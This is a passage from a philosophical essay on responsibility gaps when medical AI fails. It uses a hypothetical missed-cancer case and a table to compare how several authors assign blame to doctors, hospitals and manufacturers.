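This duty explains the case that Wood's account handled badly. The commander who launches a weapon she doesn't understand is at fault because she has too little control over what it does. People have the duty only as far as they can influence how the machine is chosen, limited or used, so responsibility still requires some control, though that control can come earlier than the harm. A junior doctor, for example, can't be at fault for failing to ensure control over software that her hospital bought years before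 she arrived and won't let her question.

Verdicchio and Perin define the duty more precisely. They consider a doctor who misses a patient's cancer because an imaging system failed to mark it, and they judge her responsibility by what they call the principle of confidence. Under this principle, a driver may assume that other drivers will stop at a red light unless she can see that one is not slowing down. Similarly, a doctor may normally trust an imaging system, but she has to contradict it when there are clear signs that it is wrong. She may be responsible if she trusted it despite concrete and serious doubts or used it for an unapproved purpose.

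This rule would spare doctors from having to prove their innocence every time a system failed. But Verdicchio and Perin acknowledge a serious problem with it. A doctor will notice signs of an error only if she examines the system's output, and relying on the system was supposed to save her that work. They also admit that it is too early to assume some of these systems are reliable. Given how often doctors in experiments followed wrong advice, the rule might excuse a large share of missed errors. That could be fair to the doctors, but then the hospital and the manufacturer should have to show that they took proper care.

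Even if everyone takes proper care, a patient may die without anyone being at fault. This is still a responsibility gap in the plain sense, but a much less disturbing one, because nobody should have acted differently. A better version of the third premise would therefore require that people did what they reasonably could to control the machine, not that someone be to blame for every death.

### One missed cancer

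The views differ most clearly when no doctor looks at the scan. Suppose a hospital lets a program clear chest scans of patients without symptoms. The head of radiology tested it first and found that it missed 2 in 100 cancers, while her own staff missed 3 in 100. She limited its use to patients like those in the test and had colleagues re-read a sample of the scans every week. The program misses a cancer in one woman, who later dies of it.

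| View | Who is responsible for the death | What it implies for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Control is necessary at the moment of action | Nobody | A radiologist must check each scan |
| Wood | The head of radiology, though she may have done nothing wrong | It can continue if the risk is reasonable |
| Tigard | The head of radiology, if the miss traces back to her, and otherwise nobody | It should not look for a culprit if there is none |
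| Danaher | No special exemption, since the choice was not tragic | It needs some other reason to accept a gap |
| Mainz and colleagues | Possibly nobody, which may be slightly good | It has one more reason to automate if its staff are likely to do wrong |
| Veluwenkamp and Hindriks | This is the wrong question | It should ask whether the program has more power than moral control |
| Duty to ensure control | Nobody, if the head of radiology and the manufacturer did their duty | It should keep testing and sampling |

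Wood writes about weapons, but he thinks his argument extends to other fields with some changes. His verdict is closer to the last one than the table suggests. He would say the death resulted from a decision that the head of radiology made and can explain, a supporter of the duty would say she is not at fault, and both can be true. She can meet the family, tell them why the hospital used the program and show them the test results, and still have nothing to apologise for except the outcome. Verdicchio and Perin would probably still object to the arrangement, because they think a patient's right to an explanation requires a doctor to take an active part in every decision.

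Now suppose that the manufacturer had warned the head of radiology that an update made the program worse at reading women's scans, and she ignored the warning. Wood and supporters of the duty would hold her responsible, and Tigard presumably would too. But if responsibility requires control at the moment of action, she is not responsible, because she was asleep when the program cleared the scan and could not have stopped it. That conclusion is very hard to believe, which is the best reason to reject the requirement.

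The requirement goes wrong in the opposite way if a radiologist does check each scan. Suppose the hospital gives her 20 seconds per scan, the program marks the woman's scan as clear, and the radiologist agrees. She was there and could have objected, so she would be responsible under a rule based only on control at the moment of action. But the person who set the 20-second limit had more control over whether anyone would find the cancer.
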